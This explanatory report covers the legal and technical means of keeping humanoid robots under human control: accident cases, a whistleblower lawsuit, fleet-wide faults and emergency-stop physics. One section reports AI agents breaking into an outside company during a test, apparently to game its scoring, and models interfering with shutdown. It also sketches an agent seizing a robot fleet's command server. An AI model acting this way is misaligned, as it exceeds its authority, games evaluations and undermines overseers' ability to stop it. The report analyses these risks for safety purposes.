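# Keeping strong, fast and autonomous humanoid and cyborg-like machines under human control: the legal and ethical means

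## What are these machines, and what does it mean to control them?

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with a torso, a head and two arms, on legs or wheels. Companies build robots in this shape because doors, stairs, shelves and tools suit a human body, and because one such machine could in principle do many different jobs. Factories now produce them in the tens of thousands. Some weigh as much as an adult, a few outrun any athlete, and software increasingly chooses their movements without a person directing each one. Human control over these machines depends partly on engineering, which determines whether somebody can steer or stop them. It also depends on legal and ethical rules about who may sell or use them, who is responsible for the harm they do, and what part a person must keep in their decisions.

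There is no settled definition of a humanoid. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) requires a torso, a head with sensors, two arms, two legs and hands that can shift an object within the grip, but accepts wheeled and stationary versions as labelled variants. In *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, the legal scholars Barfield, Weng and Pagallo define humanoids by their human-like appearance in form and behaviour. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the work of a study group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, which declined to define the word. Requiring any one trait excludes machines that seem to belong, while accepting any human-like trait includes far too many. The group prefers to classify robots by what they can do. A loose definition that covers machines with either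 legs or wheels matches what makers sell as humanoids, but a statute would need a tighter one.

### Balance, autonomy and teleoperation

A robot's legs matter more for safety than its face. Engineers call the area enclosed by a machine's points of contact with the floor its support polygon. As long as the centre of mass stays above that area, the machine can stand with its motors off, as a table does. A two-legged robot has a small support polygon that changes with every step, and it stays up only because its controller keeps correcting its balance. Such a robot is called dynamically stable, and it may fall when it loses power.

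An industrial arm bolted to the floor is normally safe once its brakes are on and its power is off, but a two-legged robot in the same condition may topple. Prather and Keller advise engineers to assume that a locked pose is unstable. They add that most robot safety standards rest on the unwritten assumption that a robot's base is fixed or statically stable.

An autonomous machine chooses its own movements toward a task without a person directing each one. In teleoperation, a person moves the robot from a distance, for instance with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. One product often offers both. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists three operating modes for its factory humanoid: autonomous, teleoperated through virtual reality, and controlled from a tablet. In practice, a person teleoperating a legged robot controls only some of its movements, choosing the direction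 and gesture while software keeps the robot balanced.

Autonomy is also separate from learning, since a robot that follows fixed, pre-programmed logic can finish a task without human help. The IEEE group sketches a scale that starts with such robots at level 0. At level 2, a policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) plans the task while conventional code controls the movements. At level 3, the planning policy keeps learning while the robot works, and at level 4, a single, continuously learning policy governs everything from sensing to motion. The higher levels are harder to regulate because a robot's behaviour may change after it has been tested.

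### Size, strength, speed and number

In 2025 the IEEE group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. The average machine was 163 cm tall and weighed 66 kg, about the size of a small adult. Nearly all had a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

Some models are much larger than average. Atlas is 1.9 m tall and weighs 90 kg. The company Humanoid makes a two-legged model that is 1.79 m tall and also weighs 90 kg, according to its *Alpha Bipedal* page, and a wheeled model that is 2.2 m tall and weighs 300 kg, according to its *HMND 01 Alpha Wheeled* page. The GD01, from the Chinese maker Unitree, is heavier still, at about 500 kg with a pilot seated in its torso. The Standard's *Unitree unveils world's first mass-produced manned mecha from 3.9 million yuan* (2026) describes a company video in which the machine punches down a brick wall.

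A robot's weight doesn't reliably indicate how much it can lift, though. The 300 kg wheeled robot has a payload of 15 kg. Atlas lifts 50 kg briefly and 30 kg for longer, which a fit adult can also manage. According to the repair site iFixit, NEO, a soft-bodied home robot from 1X, weighs about 30 kg and lifts roughly 70 kg. Prather and Keller still rank humanoids below conventional automation for heavy lifting, speed and precision. Atlas's clear advantage over a human worker is endurance. Its battery lasts four hours, or two with heavy loads. It then walks to a charging station, swaps the battery itself in three minutes and goes back to work, so nobody should rely on the battery running out to stop it.

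Humanoid robots have improved fastest in speed. According to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), a robot from the smartphone maker Honor won the 21 km race on 19 April 2026 in 50 minutes 26 seconds, navigating on its own. The human record, which Jacob Kiplimo set in March, is about 57 minutes. The winning robot in 2025 took 2 hours 40 minutes. Most robots in the 2025 race needed operators to guide them the whole way, and only six teams finished, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

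A remotely controlled Honor robot crossed the line first in the 2026 Beijing half-marathon, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but lost after its time was adjusted. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) explains that the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled entries by 1.2, which turns 48:19 into about 58 minutes. Only about 40% of the robots ran autonomously, so the race is good evidence of what the best machines can do but weaker evidence about the typical one.

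Robots also outrun humans over short distances, though by a smaller margin. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports a 100 m run in 8.86 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58. These are racing machines on prepared courses, and Humanoid lists a top speed of only 2 m/s for its 90 kg biped. The difference matters because a moving body's energy grows with the square of its speed. A 90 kg robot carries 180 joules at 2 m/s, but would carry about 2,200 joules at the half-marathon winner's average speed of about 7 m/s.

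China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to produce more than 100,000 over the full year, according to an industry ministry official cited by Global Times. Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026) had given the same forecast in July. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry report that counted a similar number of shipments for the half-year and put China's share of the world market at 97%. That share is a Chinese industry body's estimate, and none of these figures shows how many of the robots work near people.

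### What they still do badly

Record-breaking robots still fall over. The half-marathon winner hit a barricade in the final sprint and fell, and staff had to adjust it before it could finish. At the robot games in August, one machine ran 100 m in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance just past the line and crashed, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

Hands are a larger obstacle to useful work. Prather and Keller judge robot hands to be far less dexterous than human ones, which makes any job that needs fine motor control hazardous. Liu and colleagues report that many current software methods for handling objects fail when the camera views the scene from an angle missing from the training data. Homes also involve chores that the robot has not been taught. The owner of a NEO can book an expert from 1X to guide the robot through such a chore, which also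 gives the company data for teaching it the task.

Because humanoids have a human shape, people tend to expect them to understand things as a person would. The IEEE group lists the resulting overtrust among the risks that distinguish humanoids from other robots.

### Three things called "cyborg-like"

Worries about humanoids often come with the word "cyborg", which people use for quite different things.

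One is a robot designed to pass for a living person, with skin, styled hair and a convincing voice. It has no living part. The danger here is that people may mistake it for a human, which Barfield and colleagues call "anthropomorphic deception". Global Times reports that a proposed mandatory ethics standard in China would require robots to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are switched on. Such a rule does not address the physical hazard, because a lifelike face does not make a machine any stronger.

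Another is a machine that contains living tissue, such as a limb powered by cultured muscle. So far, such machines are still laboratory work. The commercial humanoids described above run on motors and batteries.

The word "cyborg" also covers a person with worn or implanted machinery, such as a powered artificial leg, a device in the heart or brain, or an exoskeleton (a motorised frame that adds force to the wearer's limbs). In the strict sense, a cyborg is a body made partly of living tissue and partly of machinery, most often a person with built-in devices. The wearer of an exoskeleton is a borderline case because the frame comes off at the end of the shift. The pilot of a GD01 is the driver of a vehicle with arms, not a cyborg. The distinction matters because switching off an implant or a powered leg affects a person, who has rights over their own body, whereas switching off a robot that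 merely looks human does not by itself harm anyone.

### Three kinds of control

A care home may one day use a humanoid to lift residents out of bed. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) describes AIREC, a 150 kg prototype at Waseda University in Tokyo, rolling a man onto his side, as carers do to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. It can also help a person sit up. According to Tuoi Tre News' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population*, its developer, Sugano, does not expect it to be ready for care facilities until around 2030, when it would cost at least 10 million yen (about $67,000). Prather and Keller note that helping an elderly person out of bed falls outside the current standard for collaborative robots, which work near people but are supposed to avoid contact.

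*Direct control* means that a person can steer or stop the machine at this moment. A nurse using a tablet at the bedside to control a robot has it. An operator in another building who sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms also has it, but only while the connection holds.

*Supervision* means that a person watches one or more autonomous machines and steps in when needed. For example, one carer on the night shift might watch on a screen as six robots turn residents in bed on a schedule.

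*Legal control* consists of the rules on who may build, sell or use a machine, and who is legally responsible for it. In the care home, it covers any check the robot had to pass before sale, the training staff must have, and who pays if a resident breaks a hip. The robot itself cannot be held responsible because, as Barfield and colleagues point out, current law does not recognise robots as legal persons.

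A machine can be under one kind of control and not another. Suppose the home borrows a research prototype that nobody has assessed for use on patients, and a nurse keeps her thumb on the stop button through every lift. Direct control is about as strong as it can be, but legal control is weak. Now suppose the robot has passed every required check, the maker and the home have agreed in writing who is liable, and an insurer covers both. If it lifts a resident at three in the morning while the only carer on duty is dealing with a fall down the corridor, the legal requirements are met but nobody can intervene.

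Legal control can also be indirect. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters need a licence to ship certain legged robots abroad. An official who refuses a licence keeps the robot out of the destination country but does not control how it moves.

Even when a robot is under direct human control, the person controlling it may not be its owner. When a NEO owner books an expert, an employee of the manufacturer guides the robot while the owner watches. In a care home with the same arrangement, a stranger would be handling residents remotely. Supervision is similarly weak if a robot's behaviour can change without the supervisor's knowledge. Boston Dynamics advertises that once one Atlas learns a skill, the customer can deploy it across the whole fleet. If a care home had six lifting robots that shared skills this way, the night carer could start her shift to find that all six had learned a way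 of turning patients that she had never seen.

Even a stop button within reach does not give a person full control over what happens. If a carer presses it while a two-legged robot is holding a woman half out of bed, that is direct control, but the woman may still end up on the floor with the robot on top of her.

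## What harm has occurred, and what is feared?

A robot can hurt people in four broad ways. A single machine may malfunction. A person may carelessly or maliciously misuse a machine that works as designed. One software fault or intruder may affect a whole fleet because all the robots run the same software. The AI that controls a robot may pursue something its operators never asked for. Each calls for a different remedy. For example, a carer with a stop button can halt one malfunctioning robot at a bedside, but she can't stop robots with the same fault in thousands of other buildings.

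Malfunctions and careless handling have already injured people. The evidence is thinner for a whole fleet of humanoids failing at once. This appears not to have happened so far, and the fear that it might is based on arithmetic and on how manufacturers distribute software. The evidence is thinnest for an AI that pursues its own goals, and it comes from software without a body.

### What factory robots have done

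The longest record of robots hurting people comes from factories. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of fatal work injuries by keyword and found 41 deaths in 26 years, or fewer than two a year. Most involved stationary robots. A keyword search can miss deaths whose records don't mention a robot, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

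*Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes an earlier case, from 1984. A die-casting operator with 15 years' experience died when an industrial robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks before. A conventional robot arm repeats its programmed path even when someone is standing in it, so it can kill without malfunctioning.

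Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examines 369 reported accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, with yearly totals between 27 and 49. Manufacturing accounted for 355 of them, or about 96%, roughly in line with its 89% share of the country's industrial robots.

Neither count is a good guide to humanoids, because both cover only people at work. A child kicked by a robot at a show would not be counted. Research has also focused on the workplace. *Trends in Robotics Research in Occupational Safety and Health* (Liang and Cheng, 2023) found 137 relevant articles from 2012 to 2022. Human–robot collaboration and the use of exoskeletons against muscle and joint disorders were among the most popular subjects. The survey ends before companies began to sell humanoids in quantity.

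Factories also keep many robots behind fences, but humanoid makers hope their machines can work without them. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside fences within 18 months and warns that the safety standards for this are far from ready. A low death rate among fenced robots is weak evidence of how safe unfenced ones will be.

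### Injuries at robot shows

Most of the publicly reported injuries from humanoids have happened at entertainment events. In November 2025, a five-year-old girl was watching a robot perform at the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, when it kicked her in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum admitted that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a control error. The company running the show confirmed to the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) that the robot came from Unitree (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). A museum official told reporters that the operator was still in training. The girl's family repeatedly asked for proof of his qualifications but received none.

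A second kick became far more famous. On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a Unitree G1 in a blue wig was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in the north-west, when it turned and kicked a boy of about six in the stomach. Much of the coverage goes back to one Chinese newspaper, Dahe Daily, which carried the parent's account. According to Sing Tao Headline's (星岛头条) retelling in *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), the parent said that the boy was all right and that the police had dealt with the matter. When Dahe Daily rang the park for comment, the park hung up. The park later posted videos of the robot wearing a sign with an apology that blamed its kung-fu master.

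The parent also told Dahe Daily that the park's manager had been controlling the robot, according to 林芷瑩 of the Hong Kong site HK01, in *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*. That detail was lost as the video spread. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) quotes one viewer who assumes for the sake of argument that the robot was autonomous and asks who would be responsible, and another who is sure that it knew what it was doing. If the parent is right, this was a case of careless use. The manager presumably chose the move and the robot's software carried it out, with no person or sensor making sure the space was clear.

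Other cases look more like malfunctions. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path at a shopping centre in Chengdu, moved towards the crowd and knocked down an elderly spectator, who was bruised. In May, a robot performing at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped, fell and began throwing kung-fu kicks towards nearby performers. NDTV attributes this to confusion in a crowd, but a robot that carried on with its routine after falling would look much the same.

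The shows in Xiangyang, Urumqi and Chengdu had no physical barrier between the robot and the audience. An amusement-park manager, under the pseudonym Huang Nan, told China Newsweek that anyone can easily enter the business. One leading maker's humanoid sold for 99,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) in 2025, newer models cost less than a tenth of that, and a beginner can quickly learn to work the remote control. Huang's park trains all its staff, posts a safety officer at every performance and bans large, fast movements while children interact with a robot, but no common standard requires these precautions. The magazine cites a market estimate that robot rental in China will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026, which would put many more robots in front of crowds.

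No one reportedly meant to hurt anyone in these cases. Someone could still deliberately misuse any strong machine that responds to whoever holds the controller, but the harm on public record so far has come from negligence and technical failure.

### Nobody keeps count

No country appears to keep a public register of injuries from humanoids. In China, experts are still calling for mandatory reporting of accidents involving robots in shopping centres, parks and schools, according to China Newsweek. The closest international equivalent to a register is a monitor of AI incidents and hazards of every kind, run by the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy states. One entry, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), contains an AI-generated summary of allegations in a lawsuit. According to a notice, the monitor's contents should not be treated as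 the official view of the OECD or its members.

The public therefore learns of accidents by chance. The girl in Xiangyang lost her teeth in a public museum, yet the case drew wide attention only about nine months later. In Urumqi, the parent doubted that the park would have admitted anything if other parents had not supplied evidence. A bruise in a warehouse may never become public if nobody films it. The known cases show what can go wrong, but working out how often would take reliable counts of injuries and of the hours robots spend near people.

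### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most detailed allegations about a humanoid's strength come from Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoids for factories and, eventually, homes. In spring 2025, *Figure*, a profile of the company for investors (Zou, Parikh and Segal, 2025), presented him as evidence of the company's seriousness. He sat on national and international standards committees, and his plans for the robots included backup torque sensors, measures to limit the harm from falls and certified override systems.

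Figure dismissed Gruendel in September 2025. On 21 November he sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His central claim concerns impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot. The complaint says that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force at which people start to feel pain, according to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could Crush Human Skull*. That comparison rests on a measurement, but Gruendel also gave his own estimate that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The danger of a blow also depends on where it lands and how large an area it hits.

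The complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the steel door. If that is accurate, it is more worrying than the test results, because the robot struck that hard without anyone telling it to.

Other allegations are about how the company was run. The law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) lists allegations that the company had no formal system for recording accidents and near misses, and that a safety feature was removed for appearance's sake without the safety team's approval. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Gruendel had presented a safety plan to two prospective investors and that, by his account, Figure "gutted" it in the same month that the company closed a large funding round.

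Figure rejects all of these claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to the complaint, however, managers told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction.

Gruendel is suing Figure over his dismissal, but a verdict might not settle whether the robot is dangerous. DDG explains that one of the Californian statutes he relies on protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. A jury could find his belief reasonable without finding that the robots were unsafe. Another statute presumes retaliation if a dismissal comes within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, but the employer can rebut the presumption. If Figure showed that it dismissed him for poor work, it would win without proving anything about the robot. No judgment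 or settlement appears to have been made public by early October 2026, so the allegations remain untested.

### One fault in ten thousand robots

So far, each accident has involved one machine in one place, but shared software could change that. Zou and colleagues write that Figure runs its robots on a single in-house AI model, Helix. Atlas robots, as noted earlier, can share a learned skill across a fleet, and a mistake can spread the same way.

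Suppose 10,000 robots are at work, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, an average of one robot fails per day, and ten or more fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. Hospitals can treat the injured, and a care home can replace a broken robot with a borrowed one.

Now suppose that every robot has the same hidden fault, and that a single event, still with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a day, sets it off in all of them. The long-run average is still one failure a day, but on average nothing happens for about 27 years, and then 10,000 robots fail on the same day. The chance of such a day within any ten-year period is about 31%. There would be no spare robots to borrow, and the injured would all need help at once.

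The shared fault is also harder to anticipate. Over five years, a fleet with independent faults would produce about 1,800 separate failures, and engineers could study each of them. A fleet with the shared fault would have an 83% chance of having no failures in that time, and its owner might take that record as proof of safety.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If a shared model misreads one rare scene, such as a child half-hidden behind a curtain, the robots will fail one at a time, as each meets that scene. They fail together when the same trigger reaches all of them at once, as with a bad update or a command from a central server. Security researchers have found weaknesses in commercial humanoids that could let an intruder take control of them. Sharing also lets a maker that finds a fault correct it in every robot at once. A maker that releases updates to a few robots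 first may catch a mistake before the rest receive it. Neither measure helps much against an intruder who controls the update system.

A fleet of 10,000 robots is plausible. Figure's first production line can build up to 12,000 a year, and Thubron reports that the company forecasts more than 200,000 in factories and homes by 2029. With 200,000 robots, the same rate of independent faults would cause an average of 20 failures a day, while a shared fault could affect all 200,000.

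### Software that exceeds its instructions

The most dramatic fear is that the AI controlling a fleet will work against the people it is supposed to serve. This has not happened with robots, but it has happened, in a limited sense, with software agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. In July 2026, agents undergoing a cyber-security test by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack an outside company. METR, which evaluates such models, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In laboratory experiments, some language models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

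These episodes show that a capable system can pursue a goal by means its operators never authorised, and that the barriers around a test can fail to contain it. They also show that an ordinary objective, such as getting a good score, can be enough to cause this without any hatred of people or wish for power.

They are much weaker evidence about machines with bodies, because the agents were working with code and networks, where today's AI is strong. A robot has to deal with stairs, door handles and its own balance, where AI is still unreliable. The software is also different. In Helix, as Zou and colleagues describe it, one model interprets the scene and the spoken instruction seven to nine times a second, while a faster one turns the result into movement 200 times a second. Such a system has little opportunity to form a long plan of its own when it folds a shirt on request. That could change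 if companies put long-running agents in charge of what their robots do all day.

A software agent that can break into a company's servers might also break into the server that sends instructions to a fleet of robots. The robots would then carry out the agent's commands, even if their own software had developed no unwanted goal. No such attack appears to have taken place, but software agents have already shown that they can break into servers, and companies are now building robots in large numbers.

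### Are the worst fears premature?

There is a good case that the fears are exaggerated. The known injuries from humanoids are lost teeth and bruises, and a barrier with a trained operator behind it would probably have prevented most of them. Even record-breaking robots fall over, and Prather and Keller rate robot hands well below human ones. A hostile fleet would need electricity, spare parts and repairs, which people now supply and could withhold.

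Sceptics can add that the fear draws on the industry's own advertising. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI ...*, asked whether Figure had exaggerated the scale of its best-known factory project, at BMW. The company's founder said in June 2026 that about 740 of its robots were operating, well under 1% of the number it forecasts for 2029. Koetsier points out that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. Anyone who infers from such demonstrations that robots could soon overpower people is trusting the marketing as much as an eager investor does. Lurid fears may also distract from ordinary measures, such as barriers and training, that would protect children at shows this year.

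Koetsier's point is also a reason to avoid complacency, since a good demonstration doesn't show how robots will behave in the rare and confusing situations in which they hurt people. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who estimates that humanoids are about ten years behind self-driving cars in the systems for recording failures and learning from them. Cass's company sells data services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the lack of any public register of accidents is consistent with it.

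The sceptics' case is strong for present machines, but it may not stay strong for long. The winning time for robots in the Beijing half-marathon fell by more than two-thirds in a single year. Robots' hands may improve more slowly than their legs, but nobody knows how much more slowly, and a heavy robot can hurt someone without dexterous hands. The mild accident record gives some reassurance about faults in individual machines, which would cause a steady trickle of injuries, though nobody is counting them. It gives little reassurance about a fault shared by a whole fleet, because the fleet can appear safe until it fails.

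## Can a person stop or supervise such a machine in time?

Safety engineers for factory machines assume that a machine without power is harmless. When someone presses the emergency stop button on a conveyor, switches cut the current to the motors, friction or brakes stop the belt, and it stays still while the power is off. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so the same button could make it fall on the person who pressed it.

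### From the button to the standstill

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on a bolted-down arm | Effect on a walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Coasts or brakes to a halt | Collapses or topples |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Halts smoothly, then rests on its brakes | Stops on its feet, then falls unless it has already sat or lain down |
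| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | Holds its position | Stands and keeps balancing |

If a humanoid loses power while its knees are bent, its joints fold and it falls. Brakes that lock the joints don't prevent a fall either, because in a brisk walk the robot's centre of mass is not above its feet for much of each step.

Keeping the power on avoids the fall but fits badly with ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard. The standard accepts only Categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off, and a robot that halts and balances indefinitely has made a Category 2 stop. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, ran into this problem at Siemens when they put a Unitree G1, the model that kicked the boy in Urumqi, into a factory-style test cell. Their robot halts and stays balanced, which they tentatively compare to a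 Category 1 stop, but they have not established whether or when its power goes off.

The team also timed each step of a stop. The G1 carries a small cube between two workstations, and a light curtain (a row of light beams) guards the open side of the cell. When someone breaks a beam, the curtain responds within 11 milliseconds. A safety controller, a computer that checks itself for faults, takes another 19 to 50 milliseconds to read the signal and send a stop command. The wireless message normally takes 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the robot takes up to 20 more to process it. The G1 then takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a balanced halt. It can brake quickly with both feet on the floor, but if one foot is in the air, it must put that foot down first. Braking too hard can also make it fall.

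Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it taken up by the robot's own movement. The system tolerates a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the wireless link as lost. Adding that full delay would bring the total to almost 1.3 seconds.

In the G1 cell, the robot's balancing software performs the slowest step of an emergency stop. It runs on an ordinary computer, and nobody can yet certify this step. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, two heavy-duty switches do the same job by cutting the power, and engineers calculate that this part fails dangerously about once in 690 million hours. No comparable figure exists for the software.

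This weakens the emergency stop. A switch that cuts the power works even when the software has gone wrong, which is when people need it most, whereas a balanced stop relies on at least part of that software. Designers can reduce this dependence by keeping the balance controller separate from the AI that chooses the robot's tasks. They can also add a timer that cuts the power if the robot has not halted within a second or two. The robot may then fall, but that could do less harm than letting it keep hitting someone.

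### How hard a robot falls

A rough calculation shows the scale of the danger. As an illustration, take a humanoid of average weight, 66 kg, and suppose that its centre of mass drops 0.8 m as it falls. The energy released is mass times gravity times height:

E = mgh = 66 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 520 joules.

For comparison, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, limits how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body. Its limits mark roughly where pain begins. The values usually cited for the chest are a force of 280 newtons in a brief impact and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. If the chest behaves like a spring, the energy it absorbs at that limit is:

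F²/2k = 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules.

The fall releases about 330 times as much energy, but it would not do 330 times the harm, because only part of that energy enters the person's body. The floor and the robot's joints and shell absorb some of it, and a glancing blow pushes the person aside instead of compressing the chest. Pain also begins well below the level of serious injury. Even so, the impact would exceed the limit if just 0.3% of the energy went into the chest.

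Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing humanoid could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person underneath it, so the danger continues after the impact. The limit for sustained force on the chest is usually given as 140 newtons, half the limit for a brief impact. A 66 kg robot weighs about 650 newtons, though the floor would normally carry some of that weight, and how much reaches the person depends on how the robot lands. Prather and Keller regard safe contact limits for humanoids as completely unknown, because the research behind the specification concerns single robot arms.

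Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that manufacturers knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid. It adds that some models now approach 200 pounds (91 kg). That weight would raise the energy in the example to more than 700 joules.

### Stopping on its feet

If cutting the power is dangerous, the robot needs a controller that can bring it to a standing stop from whatever it is doing, which is not always possible. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated stops from many moments of a task and trained a neural network to continuously estimate the chance that a stop would succeed. The network can also trigger a stop by itself when that chance starts to drop, before the robot reaches a state from which it can only fall. However, it covers only a known task in a known setting, so it would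 not cover a robot in a home, where neither is known in advance.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that restriction by training one stopping controller for the G1 that needs no information about the robot's task. Two other networks estimate whether a stop is still feasible. One estimates the probability of success from the results of earlier simulated stops, and the other computes a danger score from the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both networks' outputs have been favourable over the last few moments. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement and the body sinks instead of dropping freely.

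In simulation, the controller stopped the robot safely in 96.4% of 179,650 cases. It succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 m/s, and it could recover from speeds up to around 2 to 3 m/s. The half-marathon winner averaged about 7 m/s, more than twice that limit.

The average probably overstates how well the stop works in emergencies. The simulated cases began at random moments in recorded human movements, whereas people press a stop button after something has gone wrong, such as the robot tripping. Long and colleagues also ran a harder test with 59 clips of walking, dancing, fighting and running, triggering the stop near the riskiest moment of each. The stop failed at least once in ten attempts on 14 of the clips, and every time on the most difficult ones.

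The two networks approved only 3.89% of the stops that ended in a fall, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. If both figures describe the same simulated cases, the networks also rejected roughly a third of the stops that would have worked. A robot with this system would therefore sometimes drop to the ground when it could have stopped safely on its feet. That may be the right trade-off if the descent is gentle and nobody is underneath.

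A robot travels some distance before it stops, even when the stop button works. Suppose a robot is walking at 1.5 m/s, a brisk human pace, when a child runs in front of it. A person needs about a second to notice and press the button, and the signal takes another 0.2 seconds. The robot then brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 m before braking begins and 1.5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 0.56 m while braking, or about 2.4 m. Three-quarters of that distance comes from the delay, so an automatic sensor that eliminated the person's reaction time would help more than better brakes. At 7 m/s, with the same delay and braking, the robot would travel about 21 m before stopping, even if it could brake that hard without falling.

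Factory engineers use a similar calculation to decide where to put a light curtain. ISO 13855, the standard on safe distances, gives the formula S = K × T + C. K is the speed of an approaching person, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the total stopping time, and C is a margin for how far a hand can reach through the beams before being detected. The Siemens cell's stopping time of 1.1 seconds makes K × T 1.76 m, which exceeds the cell's 1.5 m width even before C is added. The formula also doesn't account for movement of the hazard. A robot walking towards the curtain at 1 m/s could close the gap by up to another 1.1 m before stopping.

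### Speed limits, force limits and controlled descent

Because a stop may come too late or make the robot fall, engineers also try to make it less dangerous before anyone presses a button.

A speed limit is the simplest of these measures. New Chinese national standards, due to take effect on 1 April 2027, advise that humanoids move at no more than 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed, the robot in the example would stop within about 0.7 m instead of 2.4 m, and the energy of its forward motion would drop from 74 joules to 8. But the robot must first detect that someone is near, and a slow robot can still fall. A speed limit wouldn't reduce the 520 joules in the earlier example, which come from the robot's height and weight.

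A force limit caps how hard the robot can push or strike, either by restricting its motors or by making it stop on contact. Soft covers help by spreading the blow and sensing it early. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting test methods for such covers on service robots in *Robotics — Performance test methods for components of service robots*. But a useful robot often needs to be strong. Lifting half the weight of a 70 kg care-home resident takes about 340 newtons, well above the 140 newtons cited for lasting pressure on the chest, although broad padded arms would spread the load. A cap on motor force, like a speed limit, does not reduce the weight of a falling robot.

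In a controlled descent, the robot uses its remaining power to kneel, sit or fold up before its motors switch off. According to Mint, the German company Neura Robotics says its two-legged model, which weighs about 80 kg, tries to recover its balance after a fault such as a dead knee joint and collapses onto itself if that fails. A robot that has reached the floor can safely lose power, so a controlled descent could also meet the requirements for a Category 1 emergency stop.

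Prather and Keller's study group at the IEEE describes a range of ways a robot could respond to a stop command or a fault. The crudest is to cut all power, and applying the brakes is slightly better. A more capable robot curls up, regardless of its surroundings, to reduce the area it endangers. One with better perception first checks its surroundings and picks the safest way down, ideally with enough reserve power in its joints to do so after the main supply fails. The most demanding design never takes a position in which a sudden loss of power would endanger someone. For example, it might keep its weight on the side away from a nearby person so that it would fall away from them.

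All of this needs time and clear floor space. A robot carrying a resident from bed to chair cannot curl up without dropping or crushing her. For such work, the physical protections suggested by the study group look more dependable than any stopping software. They include air bags, a low centre of gravity and an overhead frame that catches the robot.

### One supervisor, thirty robots

Companies hope that one person will be able to look after many robots. How many depends on how often the robots need help. Suppose each robot needs two minutes of attention an hour. Thirty robots would take up a supervisor's whole hour, leaving no time for breaks or anything unexpected.

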